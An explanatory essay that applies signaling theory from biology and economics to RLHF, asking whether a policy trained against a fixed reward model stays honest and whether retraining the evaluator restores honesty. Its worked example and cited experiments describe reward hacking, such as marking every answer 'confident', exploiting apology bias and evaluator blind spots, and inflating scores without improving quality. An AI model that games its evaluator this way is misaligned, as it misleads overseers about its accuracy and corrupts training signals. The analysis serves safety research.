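# Fixed reward models and adapting receivers in the theory of honest signaling

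## How honest signaling works and where training fits

Signaling theory, a part of game theory and evolutionary biology, studies communication between parties whose interests differ. Its main puzzle is why anyone should rely on a signal when the sender could gain by faking it. One standard answer is that receivers respond less as false signals become more common, so faking stops benefiting the sender. Developers now train language models by scoring their outputs, often with a rule that, unlike these receivers, stays the same throughout a training run. Researchers can therefore ask whether the theory's results about honesty fail in training, and whether repeatedly retraining the scorer would restore them.

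### Signaling games

A signaling game has two players, a sender and a receiver. The sender knows some fact and emits a signal. The receiver sees the signal but not the fact, and chooses an action. What each player gets may depend on the fact, the signal and the action. The sender's strategy is a rule that assigns a signal to each possible fact, and the receiver's strategy is a rule that assigns an action to each signal. A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other against the other player's strategy. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other.

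*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) gives three conditions for this. The sender uses only signals that maximise its expected payoff, given the receiver's rule. The receiver takes only actions that maximise its own expected payoff, given what it believes after each signal. Those beliefs must also be correct, meaning that they follow by Bayes' rule from the prior odds and what the sender actually does. Most of the dispute about training stems from this last condition, which is easy to overlook.

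Equilibria differ in how much the receiver learns from the signal. In a separating equilibrium, each kind of sender uses a different signal, so the receiver learns which kind it is facing. In a pooling equilibrium, all kinds send the same signal and the receiver learns nothing. In between are mixed equilibria, which biologists often call hybrid, where the signal changes the odds of each kind but leaves the receiver uncertain.

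Sobel calls a game cheap talk when the signal has no direct effect on either player's payoff. Such a game always has an equilibrium in which nobody communicates anything, since a receiver who ignores signals gives the sender no reason to make them informative. If every kind of sender also ranks the receiver's actions in the same order, no equilibrium conveys anything that changes what the receiver does. Costly signals, which directly reduce the sender's payoff, can convey more, provided the reduction matters more to some kinds of sender than to others.

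In this literature, an "honest" signal is one that tracks the truth. Searcy and Nowicki (2019), in *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception*, count a signal as reliable if some feature of it consistently correlates with an attribute of the signaler or its surroundings, and if receivers benefit from knowing that attribute. This definition does not depend on intent. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, an essay that explains signaling games to lay readers, similarly describes reward as making behavior more frequent, whether or not a mind is behind it. This description also fits a language model, whose training makes some outputs more frequent whether or not anything in the model amounts to a wish to deceive.

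### The begging chick

The biologist John Maynard Smith devised the Sir Philip Sidney game, which is usually used to model a chick begging its parent for food. *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger* notes that biologists widely regard begging as an honest sign of need that guides how parents feed their young. Even so, selection favours chicks that demand more than their parents would willingly give.

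Kane and Zollman (2015) set out the payoffs in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*. The chick is either needy or healthy, and only the chick knows which. A fed chick has fitness 1. An unfed chick has fitness 1 − a if it is needy and 1 − b if it is healthy, where a is larger than b. The parent has fitness 1 if it keeps the food and 1 − d if it gives the food away. Begging takes effort e, which lowers the chick's fitness. Because the two are related, each one's payoff also includes the other's fitness, weighted by k.

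Suppose a = 0.8, b = 0.4, d = 0.3 and k = 0.5, and one chick in four is needy. Feeding a needy chick is worth 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.1 to the parent, and feeding a healthy one is worth 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.3 = −0.1. The parent would like to feed only the needy chicks, but if it cannot tell them apart, it does better to keep the food. A healthy chick gains 0.4 from the food and loses 0.5 × 0.3 from the harm to its parent, for a net gain of 0.25. A needy chick's net gain is 0.65. Both want the food, so the parent would learn nothing from costless begging.

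Now suppose begging takes effort. If the effort is between 0.25 and 0.65, only needy chicks gain by begging, so a separating equilibrium exists. If the effort is smaller, healthy chicks gain by begging too, so full honesty is no longer stable. In both cases there is also a pooling equilibrium, in which chicks stay silent and parents never give food.

A penalty that falls only on false signals can keep signaling honest, so honest signals don't have to be costly. Amotz Zahavi's handicap principle, long the leading explanation of honest signals, holds that they do, based on cases like the first. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, derived the general form of the cost functions that support honest equilibria and found that the cost honest signalers bear has no effect on stability. That cost can be zero or even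 negative, as long as the trade-off facing a would-be cheat is unattractive. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* uses the same idea to explain how begging might be both honest and low-cost. The cost could rise sharply at the point where begging becomes dishonest, which honest chicks would never reach.

### The discounting argument

Suppose that begging costs 0.1, too little to keep healthy chicks quiet, and that at first only needy chicks beg. A begging chick is then certain to be needy, and parents answer every call. A healthy chick that begs anyway collects 0.25 for an outlay of 0.1, so false begging spreads. As it spreads, begging says less about need, and feeding a chick that begs is worth less to the parent:

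| Share of healthy chicks that beg | Chance that a begging chick is needy | Parent's gain from feeding it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| 33% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.25 | −0.05 |

Once more than a third of healthy chicks beg, parents do better to respond less often. This discounting reduces what healthy chicks gain from begging. A healthy chick's net gain is the response rate times 0.25, minus 0.1. That is 0.15 when parents always respond, zero when they respond 40% of the time, and negative below that. When the gain is negative, false begging declines, so begging becomes a better sign of need and parents have reason to respond again.

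Kane and Zollman compare this circle of best responses to matching pennies, a game in which neither player can settle on one fixed choice. The only equilibrium among these strategies is mixed, here with a third of healthy chicks begging and parents answering 40% of calls. In the standard model of evolution they use, populations made up of these strategies keep circling that equilibrium in closed orbits.

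The argument is sound, but its conclusion is weaker than a quick statement of it suggests. Discounting a signal shrinks the gain from sending it falsely, but it takes a cost to make that gain negative. If begging had no cost, healthy chicks would gain from begging whenever parents responded at all. Kane and Zollman observe that as the cost approaches zero, the mixed equilibrium approaches the outcome in which parents never give. Discounting also doesn't eliminate false signals, since half of all begging at equilibrium comes from healthy chicks. *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* describes such signals as "priced in" because parents have the odds right, yet a healthy chick that gets fed still takes food that its parent would have kept had it known. The parent only breaks even by responding, which puts this equilibrium at the edge of what Searcy and Nowicki would call reliable.

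### The training loop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the most familiar way to train language models on people's judgments. The model being trained is called the policy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual three steps. Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers. They then show human raters pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer each rater prefers, and fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and developers update the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

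Most versions of the last step also include a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) refers to as KL-regularization with respect to a reference policy. In its common form, training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, π is the policy, π_ref is the starting model, KL measures how far apart the two models' output probabilities lie, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty limits how far the policy can move. It does not distinguish a move towards honesty from a move away from it.

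The mapping onto a signaling game is natural enough. The policy stands in the sender's place, its wording is the signal, and the evaluator, meaning whatever scores the outputs, stands in the receiver's place and responds with a score. An evaluator can be a reward model, another language model acting as judge, or the raters themselves. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) builds this arrangement quite literally: it trains a language model as sender by reinforcement learning and freezes the parameters of the receiver, also a language model, so that the receiver becomes part of the environment. Sobel's glossary has a term for such a player. A "behavioral type" is one whom the game constrains to follow a given strategy, and a fixed evaluator fits the description. (A developer may also hold an evaluator to a rule deliberately, when new data would tempt one to revise it; game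 theorists call that commitment.)

*The Compliance Gap* (2026) instead argues that the text of models trained in this way is best understood as Bayesian persuasion, a framework in which the sender chooses how its signals will depend on the facts and a fully rational receiver draws the correct conclusion from them. This framework may suit a well-informed reader of the finished model's text, but it suits the training loop less well, because a reward model doesn't change how it scores text while its parameters are fixed.

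A parent that feeds healthy chicks loses fitness, and this loss leads parents to discount the signal, but a reward model loses nothing when it scores an output too highly. Its score is only a proxy for what people want. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the policy can exploit regions where the proxy is inaccurate, so that scores keep rising while quality does not (over-optimisation). Developers have to notice the inflated scores, collect new labels and retrain the reward model to correct them.

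In training, the receiver's adaptation depends largely on the update schedule, and the policy, reward model and raters change at different speeds. The policy changes with every update. The reward model changes only when someone retrains it, which may happen between runs, several times within one, or not at all. The raters usually change slowest, as they get new instructions, learn to recognise a trick, or are replaced. A fixed evaluator keeps the same rule while the policy trains, and a lagging evaluator changes its rule, but more slowly than the policy changes. Iterated retraining alternates between training a new evaluator for the latest policy and training a new policy against that evaluator. A freshly retrained reward model can still lag if the raters who label its data have not caught up with the policy.

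### A running example

The argument from here on uses a small example. A policy answers questions correctly with probability 0.6. It can detect whether each answer is correct, which is a generous assumption, and it marks the answer either "confident" or "hedged". The evaluator cannot see which answers are correct. The reward for each mark is the evaluator's estimate of the probability that an answer with that mark is correct.

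This payment rule is standard. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses a language model as the sender and a receiver whose loss is the squared distance between its action and the truth. For any fixed sender strategy, the receiver's best action is the average of the true state given the message. If the state is either correct (1) or incorrect (0), that average is the probability of correctness.

At the start 90% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones carry the confident mark. Out of all answers, that gives:

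| | Correct | Incorrect | Total | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.54 / 0.62 = 0.871 |
| Hedged | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.06 / 0.38 = 0.158 |

The confident mark therefore earns 0.713 more than the hedged one. The last parameter is the audit cost, c, which is the expected penalty for marking a wrong answer confident. If a check catches one such answer in ten and the fine is 2, c is 0.2. A correct answer marked confident earns 0.871, an incorrect one marked confident earns 0.871 − c, and any hedged answer earns 0.158. The penalty applies only to false signals, consistent with the result of Számadó and colleagues.

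### A right rule and a process that finds it

The evaluator's rewards in this example satisfy Sobel's condition on beliefs, because 0.871 and 0.158 are the true probabilities of correctness given how the policy initially marks its answers. But the policy and evaluator are not in equilibrium, because some correct answers carry the hedged mark and would receive a higher reward without it. Training will change how the policy uses the marks, after which the two figures will be right only by chance or if someone revises them.

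Biologists have long faced a version of this problem. In *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, Huttegger and Zollman point out that an equilibrium shows a population would stay where it is, but not how it got there. They report that when chick and parent disagree, fewer than 20% of random starting populations evolved to honest signaling in some of the cases studied, although it was the only strict equilibrium. Kane and Zollman drew 1,000 random versions of the game in which costly honesty was an equilibrium and ran each from 1,000 starting points. In almost half of the versions, hardly any starting point led to that equilibrium. In a matching sample of games with less costly signals, mixed equilibria were considerably easier to reach than costly honesty was in the first.

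Learning algorithms may be no better at reaching honest signaling. In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) used reinforcement learners as both sender and receiver, and most pairs did not reach the honest outcome. However, the sender in their runs was either always needy or never needy, so the signal could not tell the receiver anything new about need. The result is therefore weak evidence about honesty when the receiver is uncertain.

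An equilibrium requires the receiver's rule to be right for the sender it faces. A fixed rule that happens to be right meets this requirement, even if the receiver cannot change. Adaptation may find such a rule, and may repair it after the sender changes, but it can also lag behind the sender or circle the equilibrium without settling.

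## The case that honesty results fail for a fixed evaluator

The case against applying the honesty results to training is that the policy changes in response to a fixed evaluator's scores, but the evaluator does not change how it scores in response to the policy. If receivers' discounting keeps signals honest, a policy trained against a fixed evaluator lacks that restraint.

### From a game to an optimisation problem

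Fixing the receiver's rule removes Sobel's two conditions on the receiver, best response and correct beliefs. Only the condition on the sender is left, which is to choose signals that maximise

E[r(m) − cost(x, m)],

where x is the fact, m is the signal, r(m) is the fixed reward for that signal and cost(x, m) is what the sender pays to send it. If the cost doesn't depend on the fact, neither does the best signal. The sender then does best to send the same signal every time, and the receiver learns nothing from it.

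Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works out when a game can be reduced to a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent acting in an environment with fixed rules. Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume this model, but researchers often use them where several agents interact, by treating the other agents as part of the environment. This is correct if the other agents are frozen, but not if they are learning at the same time. A fixed reward model is frozen, so the single-agent description is exact for a policy that trains against it.

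In the running example, when false signals cost nothing (c = 0), the confident mark receives 0.713 more reward than the hedged one whether or not the answer is correct, so training teaches the policy to mark every answer as confident. Accuracy among confident answers then falls to 0.6, the policy's overall accuracy, but the evaluator still gives them a reward of 0.871, which is 0.271 too high.

Before training, the average reward is 0.62 × 0.871 + 0.38 × 0.158 = 0.6, which matches the share of correct answers. After training, it is 0.871. A developer who tracked only this average would see a 45% improvement, although the policy answers no more questions correctly and its marks no longer help anyone tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

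In the begging game, false begging reduced its own payoff. Here, the gain from marking a wrong answer confident is 0.713 whether a fifth of wrong answers are marked that way or all of them are.

### The errors that training finds

A reward of 0.871 matches the average value of confident answers at the start of training, but it is wrong for every individual answer. A correct confident answer is worth 1, so its reward is 0.129 too low, while an incorrect one is worth 0, so its reward is 0.871 too high. These errors cancel only because 87% of confident answers are correct. Training adds more incorrect confident answers, so the errors no longer cancel.

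*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies errors in a reward model by their effect on a policy trained against that model. The best-known harmful error is scoring a bad output above the best one, because a policy that maximises the score can then end up producing the bad output. Giving a bad output a score above the policy's current average but below the best output's can also do harm, because training may stall near the bad output for a while.

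Reward models can learn errors like these without anyone intending it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A policy can add an apology to a good answer or a bad one, much as it can with the confident mark at c = 0. The paper proposes letting the reward model adapt to the policy's changing internal states, so that the policy is no longer trained against a fixed reward model.

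Adapting may not protect a receiver that can't perceive the feature the sender exploits. *LLM Semantic Signaling Game and Mechanism Design* (Zhu, 2026) models a sender who steers what a language model writes and a receiver who notices only some linguistic features of the message, a limitation Zhu calls systematic blindness. The receiver may weigh the features it notices by sound statistical rules and still miss a deception that works through the others. In Zhu's simulations of phishing, changing what receivers notice and making deceptive instructions costly both reduced successful attacks. An evaluator with such a blind spot would stay exploitable even after being refit on new data, and human raters who share the blind spot would pass it on through their labels.

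### How much a drift penalty helps

A defender of current practice can reply that the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model prevents the collapse in the running example. The reply is partly right, and the mathematics shows how far it goes. With penalty weight β, the best policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training diffusion models, which generate images, derives a simple consequence that holds equally for text. The odds between any two outputs are their odds under the starting model, multiplied by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their scores.

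In the running example, 20% of wrong answers start out confident, which is odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the gap is 0.713. At β = 1 the multiplier is exp(0.713) = 2.04, so the odds rise to 0.51 and the share to about 34%. At β = 0.2 the multiplier is 35.3, the odds are 8.8 and the share is about 90%. If overall accuracy stays at 0.6 and training changes only the marks, the results are:

| Penalty weight β | Wrong answers marked confident | True accuracy of confident answers | Overpayment |
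|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 0.871 | 0 |
| 5 | 22% | 0.859 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 34% | 0.808 | 0.063 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 0.625 | 0.246 |
| No penalty | 100% | 0.600 | 0.271 |

A strong penalty keeps the damage small, but no value of β brings the share of wrong answers marked confident below its starting 20%, because marking an answer confident still raises its score. Any remaining honesty comes from the starting model. The penalty also holds back changes that a developer would want. Correct answers are subject to the same multiplier, so at β = 1 the share of them marked confident rises only from 90% to 95%. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this trade-off in general: the penalty is the most common way to keep a reward model accurate during training, but it also limits how much the policy can learn.

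The penalty can make a large difference in practice. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared policies trained on an ordinary reward model with and without it. The win rate was 40.2% with the penalty and 7.2% without it, and the KL distance from the starting point was 9.2 with the penalty and 192.6 without it. The same paper found that a reward model trained to be pessimistic needed no penalty. This weighs against the view that a fixed evaluator must fail, since it suggests that overestimated rewards cause the failure, and a fixed evaluator need not produce many of those.

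The penalty is less reliable when the reward model mistakenly gives a few outputs enormous scores. A policy can then raise its average score a lot by making those outputs slightly more likely, which adds little KL distance. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) cites work by Kwa and colleagues on this failure, which arises when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. The paper's own method uses the estimated probability that a response would beat a reference answer as the reward, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1. The payments in the running example also lie between 0 and 1, so the table does not show this problem.

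### Over-optimisation in experiments

The example holds the quality of the answers constant, but in real training quality can also fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against a fixed proxy and used the gold model to measure the quality of the outputs.

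They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, while reinforcement learning updates the policy itself. If d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, the gold score R followed

R = d(A − B·d) for best-of-n,

R = d(A − B·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where A and B are constants fitted separately for each method. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = A/(2B), and the reinforcement learning curve at d = exp(A/B − 1). The best-of-n formula also passed a genuine test: they chose it from data with n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

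Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to different failures. If the proxy score were the true score plus well-behaved noise, optimisation would partly select for lucky noise, but true quality would still rise with the proxy score. They link this effect to A. They attribute the eventual decline in true quality mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data, where its scores are less reliable. Their illustration is a proxy that learned to score longer answers higher from data in which longer answers were better. The evaluator in the running example fails in a similar way, because its payments were right only for the starting mix of answers.

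Larger proxies made B smaller, and more training data also helped. A 6-billion-parameter policy did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion. In their runs, a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy, though they warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. The result is compatible with the large benefit of a KL penalty in the pessimistic reward model experiments, because the unpenalised policy there had drifted so far that stopping it early might also have helped.

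These experiments support the case against fixed evaluators, but they measured a general preference score rather than honesty. They also used the gold model's labels as ground truth, so they leave out errors by human raters. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and cautioned that the curves might not hold for more capable models.

Later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably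 consistent across training methods and model sizes.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain the early part of the curve and add the amount of preference data to it. In their model the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy within KL distance K of its starting point, trained with M comparisons, can improve true quality by at most

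σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. While K is the smaller term, the limit grows with the square root of K, as the early gains in the 2022 experiments did. Once K passes the logarithmic term, moving further from the starting model cannot raise the limit. Only more data can, and it does so slowly. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the best achievable gold score closely tracked √(log M). Over that range the data grow 500-fold and √(log M) grows by about 40%.

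The limit assumes that developers choose which pairs to compare without knowing anything about the pairs' true quality. It therefore applies to an evaluator trained on a dataset chosen in advance. Aouad and colleagues leave for future work the case where developers choose new comparisons adaptively. In their experiments, they also selected or reweighted sampled responses and did not train a policy.

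An evaluator's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how well it will work in training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories. At each step, a fixed language model judge picked the better of two new stories from the latest policy. A larger frozen judge, trained on Reddit votes, served as the reference for quality. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on existing stories than judges that answered at once, but the policies trained by the quick judges reached a higher peak quality in seven of eight matched comparisons.

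In one pair of runs with 4-billion-parameter judges, the policy trained by the reasoning judge rose to an Elo rating of 803 and then fell to 501. The policy trained by an off-the-shelf version of the same judge, which was less accurate on the test data, ended at 542. The policy trained by the quick judge peaked at 961.

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss hold up equally well under optimisation. The newer results make that harder to rely on in general. They are not decisive, because Raychev and colleagues also trained the two kinds of judge differently, and a smaller check with a different reference judge was inconclusive. But they are what one would expect from the signaling argument, since test accuracy shows whether the evaluator's rule is right for the writers in the test set, and training replaces those writers with a policy that responds to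 the rule.

### Credulous receivers and inflated language

Economists studied receivers with fixed rules well before anyone trained a language model this way, and their results complicate the case. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, consider a sender, such as a financial analyst, who knows the true state x and reports a number m. Receivers want to take an action equal to x. The sender would like them to go higher, to x + b. A share λ of receivers are credulous and act on the report as if it were true. The others are sophisticated: they know how the sender exaggerates and work back to the truth. When both sides' losses grow with the square of the distance from their preferred action, there is an equilibrium in which the sender reports

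m = x + b/λ.

Suppose a share is worth 100, the analyst wants investors to value it at 102 on average, and a quarter of them are credulous. The analyst reports 100 + 2/0.25 = 108. Sophisticated investors subtract 8 and act on 100, while credulous ones act on 108, so the average is 102, as the analyst wanted. The report is always false, but anyone who knows the analyst's rule can work out the true value from it, so only the credulous investors are deceived.

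The sender stops exaggerating at 108 because a higher report would push the average past 102. Kartik and colleagues also analyse a single receiver who may be credulous, and get the same formula. A higher report would move a sophisticated receiver closer to 102, but it would move a credulous one, already at 108, further above it. These two effects balance at an inflation of b/λ. The fewer credulous receivers there are, the more the sender must exaggerate to reach that balance.

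Full separation requires messages to have a literal meaning that credulous receivers can believe. The sender must also gain more from a high report or a high belief when the true state is high, and the state space must be unbounded above so that there is always a higher number to report. The general results add some technical restrictions on payoffs, and they show that a fully revealing equilibrium exists, not that players will always reach it. Kartik and colleagues find similar inflation when every receiver is sophisticated but misreporting is costly. A drift penalty may have a comparable effect if the starting model is fairly honest, though it penalises distance from that model rather than from the truth.

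*Naive audience and communication bias* (Ottaviani and Squintani, 2006) studies reports on a scale with a maximum. Suppose the state x is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and b = 1. If half the receivers are credulous, the sender reports x + 2 when x is below 7.6 and 10 when it is higher, so even sophisticated receivers can't tell the higher states apart. If all receivers are credulous, the sender reports x + 1 up to a state of 9 and 10 above that.

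An entirely credulous receiver in effect lets the sender decide for it, yet Ottaviani and Squintani prove that it does better on average than an entirely sophisticated one. In this example, the credulous receiver's average squared error is about 0.93. If all receivers are sophisticated, the most informative equilibrium reveals only whether the state is above or below 3, and the error is about 3.08. They conclude that teaching receivers to be suspicious can reduce the information that reaches them.

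A fixed, gullible receiver therefore does not always make signals worthless. The analyst wants 102 when the truth is 100 and 92 when it is 90, so the report moves with the truth. The claim that signals become worthless is safer when the sender always benefits from the highest possible response, as the policy in the running example does. Its reward is highest when it marks every answer "confident", right or wrong, and it has no stronger mark to set the correct answers apart. A scale from 0 to 100 would not help if the reward kept rising with the number, since every answer would then get 100.

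With a drift penalty, however, some information survives. In the starting model, the odds that a correct answer is confident are 9 to 1, which is 36 times the odds for a wrong answer. Training multiplies both odds by the same factor, so the ratio remains 36 at every β. At β = 0.2, a reader who knew the new frequencies could treat a confident answer as 62% likely to be correct and a hedged one as 4% likely, but only one answer in 23 would be hedged. A reader who still took "confident" to mean 87% would be in the same position as the credulous investor.

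## The case that retraining the evaluator restores them

A reader who still takes "confident" to mean 87% after the policy has changed can check some recent answers and revise the figure. Developers can do the same for an evaluator by collecting new labels on the policy's latest answers and refitting the reward model. If the policy has been abusing a signal, the new labels should show it, and the refitted model then rewards the signal less. Supporters of this view can accept that a fixed evaluator fails in the ways already described, but they reply that evaluators stay fixed only between updates, so the honesty results may hold over a series of rounds even if they fail within each one.

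### One round of retraining

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) sets out the procedure as an algorithm for repeated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each round repeats the usual labelling, fitting and training, but labellers now compare answers from the current policy. Developers can fit the new reward model to these choices alone or together with those from earlier rounds, and then train the policy against it.

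Discounting happens when developers fit the new reward model. Reward models commonly assume that a labeller prefers answer y₀ to answer y₁ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀))),

where R is the score. Suppose that, other things being equal, raters choose an answer with an apology over one without it 73% of the time. The fitted model then scores the apology at about +1. If the policy starts apologising everywhere and raters tire of it, so that they choose the apologetic answer only 40% of the time, the next fit scores the apology at about −0.4. Nobody has to identify the trick or write a rule against it.

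The running example shows how this can change what the policy gains from a false signal. Suppose the audit cost c is 0.65. Under the original evaluator, marking a wrong answer as confident earns 0.063 more than hedging it, so without a drift penalty the policy learns to mark every answer as confident. Developers then label a new batch of answers and find that 60% of the confident ones are correct.

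| | Original evaluator | Refit on the new batch | Refit on both batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for "confident" | 0.871 | 0.600 | 0.704 |
| Same, less the audit cost | 0.221 | −0.050 | 0.054 |
| Payment for "hedged" | 0.158 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| Gain from marking a wrong answer confident | 0.063 | −0.208 | −0.104 |

The last column assumes batches of equal size. After either refit, the policy does better to hedge its wrong answers but still mark its correct ones confident, because correct answers don't incur the audit penalty. The next round of training therefore separates correct answers from wrong ones, which training against the original evaluator would never have done.

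The new batch contains no hedged answers, so the middle column must reuse the old reward of 0.158. An evaluator fitted only to the new batch would have no data on how to score hedged answers. Keeping the old data avoids this problem but makes the evaluator slower to lower its reward for the confident mark.

The example depends on a large audit cost. With c = 0.2, false confidence would still have a net advantage of 0.242 after the refit on the new batch, so an evaluator can adapt correctly while the policy keeps marking everything "confident". Even with c = 0.65, the honest outcome may not last, because an evaluator refit on perfectly honest marks would give "confident" a reward of 1 and make false confidence advantageous again.

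Supporters hope that rounds of retraining will lead to a reward model that would stay the same if developers trained a policy against it and then refit it. Wolf and colleagues call such a model "performatively stable", a term from research on predictions that change what they predict. This stability is close to Sobel's condition that the receiver's beliefs be correct for the sender it faces.

### A food mimic that may have become honest

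Biologists have found a signal that seems to have evolved in a similar way. Deception that harms receivers can start a coevolutionary struggle between them and the senders. Stuart-Fox (2005), in *Deception and the origin of honest signals*, credits Macías Garcia and Ramirez with raising the possibility that cheats can become honest during such a struggle.

The two biologists studied the Goodeinae, a group of live-bearing fish from central Mexico. In several species the males have a yellow band at the end of the tail. When the tail moves, the band resembles a wriggling damselfly larva, which these fish eat. The band can draw a female closer whether or not the male is a good mate. Biologists call such a signal a sensory trap because it exploits a response that evolved for another purpose.

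Macías Garcia and Ramirez compared six species. Males of *Ameca splendens*, *Chapalichthys pardalis* and *Xenotoca variata* have a conspicuous band, males of *Xenoophorus captivus* have a faint one, and males of *Characodon audax* and of a species known as *Xenotoca eiseni* have none. Species without the band suggest how females responded before it evolved, and species with elaborate bands suggest how they responded later.

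One experiment tested whether the band attracts mates by giving each female five minutes to swim near either of two males. In some trials the males differed in their natural bands, and in others the researchers painted a band on one male with nail varnish. Females of every species spent more time near the male with the conspicuous band, even when males of their own species have no band, so the attraction seems to have evolved before the band did.

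A second experiment tested whether the fish treat the band as food. The researchers kept fish without food for a day, then showed them two live tails protruding from small boxes that a motor gently rocked. Fish from species without a conspicuous band bit the banded tail. *X. variata* and *C. pardalis* did not, and across the six species the feeding response was weaker in those whose males had more elaborate bands. But when *X. variata* saw bands more conspicuous than those of its own males, it visited and bit them more.

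The other two experiments measured how strong the lure was and how much harm it did. When *C. audax* was offered a banded tail and a damselfly larva as long as the band, it attacked the tail first, so the imitation was a stronger stimulus than the food. A policy finds much the same weakness in a reward model when it finds outputs that score higher than any good answer.

To measure the harm, the researchers compared the tails of male and female *A. splendens* kept in outdoor ponds. Males had lost an average of 5.1 square millimetres of tissue and females 1.6, and most of the males' damage was in the band. They also clipped the tails of 12 males and found that those regrowing more tissue lost more weight, though this result only just reached statistical significance.

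Macías Garcia and Ramirez concluded that females' feeding response to the band and their preference for males that carried it used to go together but had since separated. In species with elaborate bands, females no longer treated the band as food, or did so much less, but they still preferred males that carried it. Since the band had also become a burden for males to display, Macías Garcia and Ramirez suggested that it could now serve as an honest ornament.

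The evidence for the change in feeding is better than the evidence that the signal is honest. The researchers did not measure whether females benefit from choosing a male with a better band, such as by having healthier offspring, or show that better bands belong to better males. Searcy and Nowicki's definition of a reliable signal requires both. A cost alone establishes neither, and Számadó and colleagues found that the cost to honest senders is not what keeps a signal honest.

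Sea lampreys show another way for a receiver to adapt, with better evidence that the signal became useful. In *Sensory trap leads to reliable communication without a shift in nonsexual responses*, Fissette, Buchinger and colleagues (2024) describe how migrating lampreys follow the odor of larvae upstream towards good spawning habitat. Males attract females with 3kPZS, a compound that is also part of that odor. Females ready to spawn have at most a week to find a male, and larvae often live close to the nests. These females tell males from larvae by a second compound, PZS. Larvae release more PZS than 3kPZS, while males do the reverse. Spawning females lose interest in 3kPZS when the mixture contains at least as much PZS.

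Spawning females thus respond to 3kPZS in combination with something else, which lets them keep the information it carries instead of discounting it everywhere. A reward model can do this too. If it has learned to score long answers highly, retraining on padded answers might teach it to reward length only when the extra text adds something. This supports retraining more strongly than discounting alone would, because discounting a signal also makes it less useful when it is true.

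Fissette and colleagues then tested females that were still migrating. They released the fish in a Michigan river that divides around an island and put a different odor in each channel. The females were attracted to synthetic mixtures with the proportions typical of larvae and of males, and showed no clear preference between them. They did prefer natural larval odor to natural male odor, and the researchers suspect that other attractive ingredients were the reason. Confusing the two sources probably does a migrating female little harm, since both lead her towards suitable streams.

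Lampreys seem to have evolved to make the distinction only where confusion harmed them. A reward model isn't harmed by its errors, so the labels have to penalize them. Retraining can teach it to tell honest answers from imitations only where the labeller has marked the difference.

### The chase-away model

Holland and Rice proposed a less hopeful account of such signals in 1998, the chase-away model. A male display begins by exploiting a bias in female perception, and induces females to mate more often, or with worse partners, than is good for them. Females then evolve to respond less. This favours males with a more extreme display, which overcomes the resistance, and females then evolve further resistance. Pizzari and Snook, in *Perspective*, contrast this antagonistic process with traditional models of sexual selection, in which mate choice raises the average fitness of both sexes.

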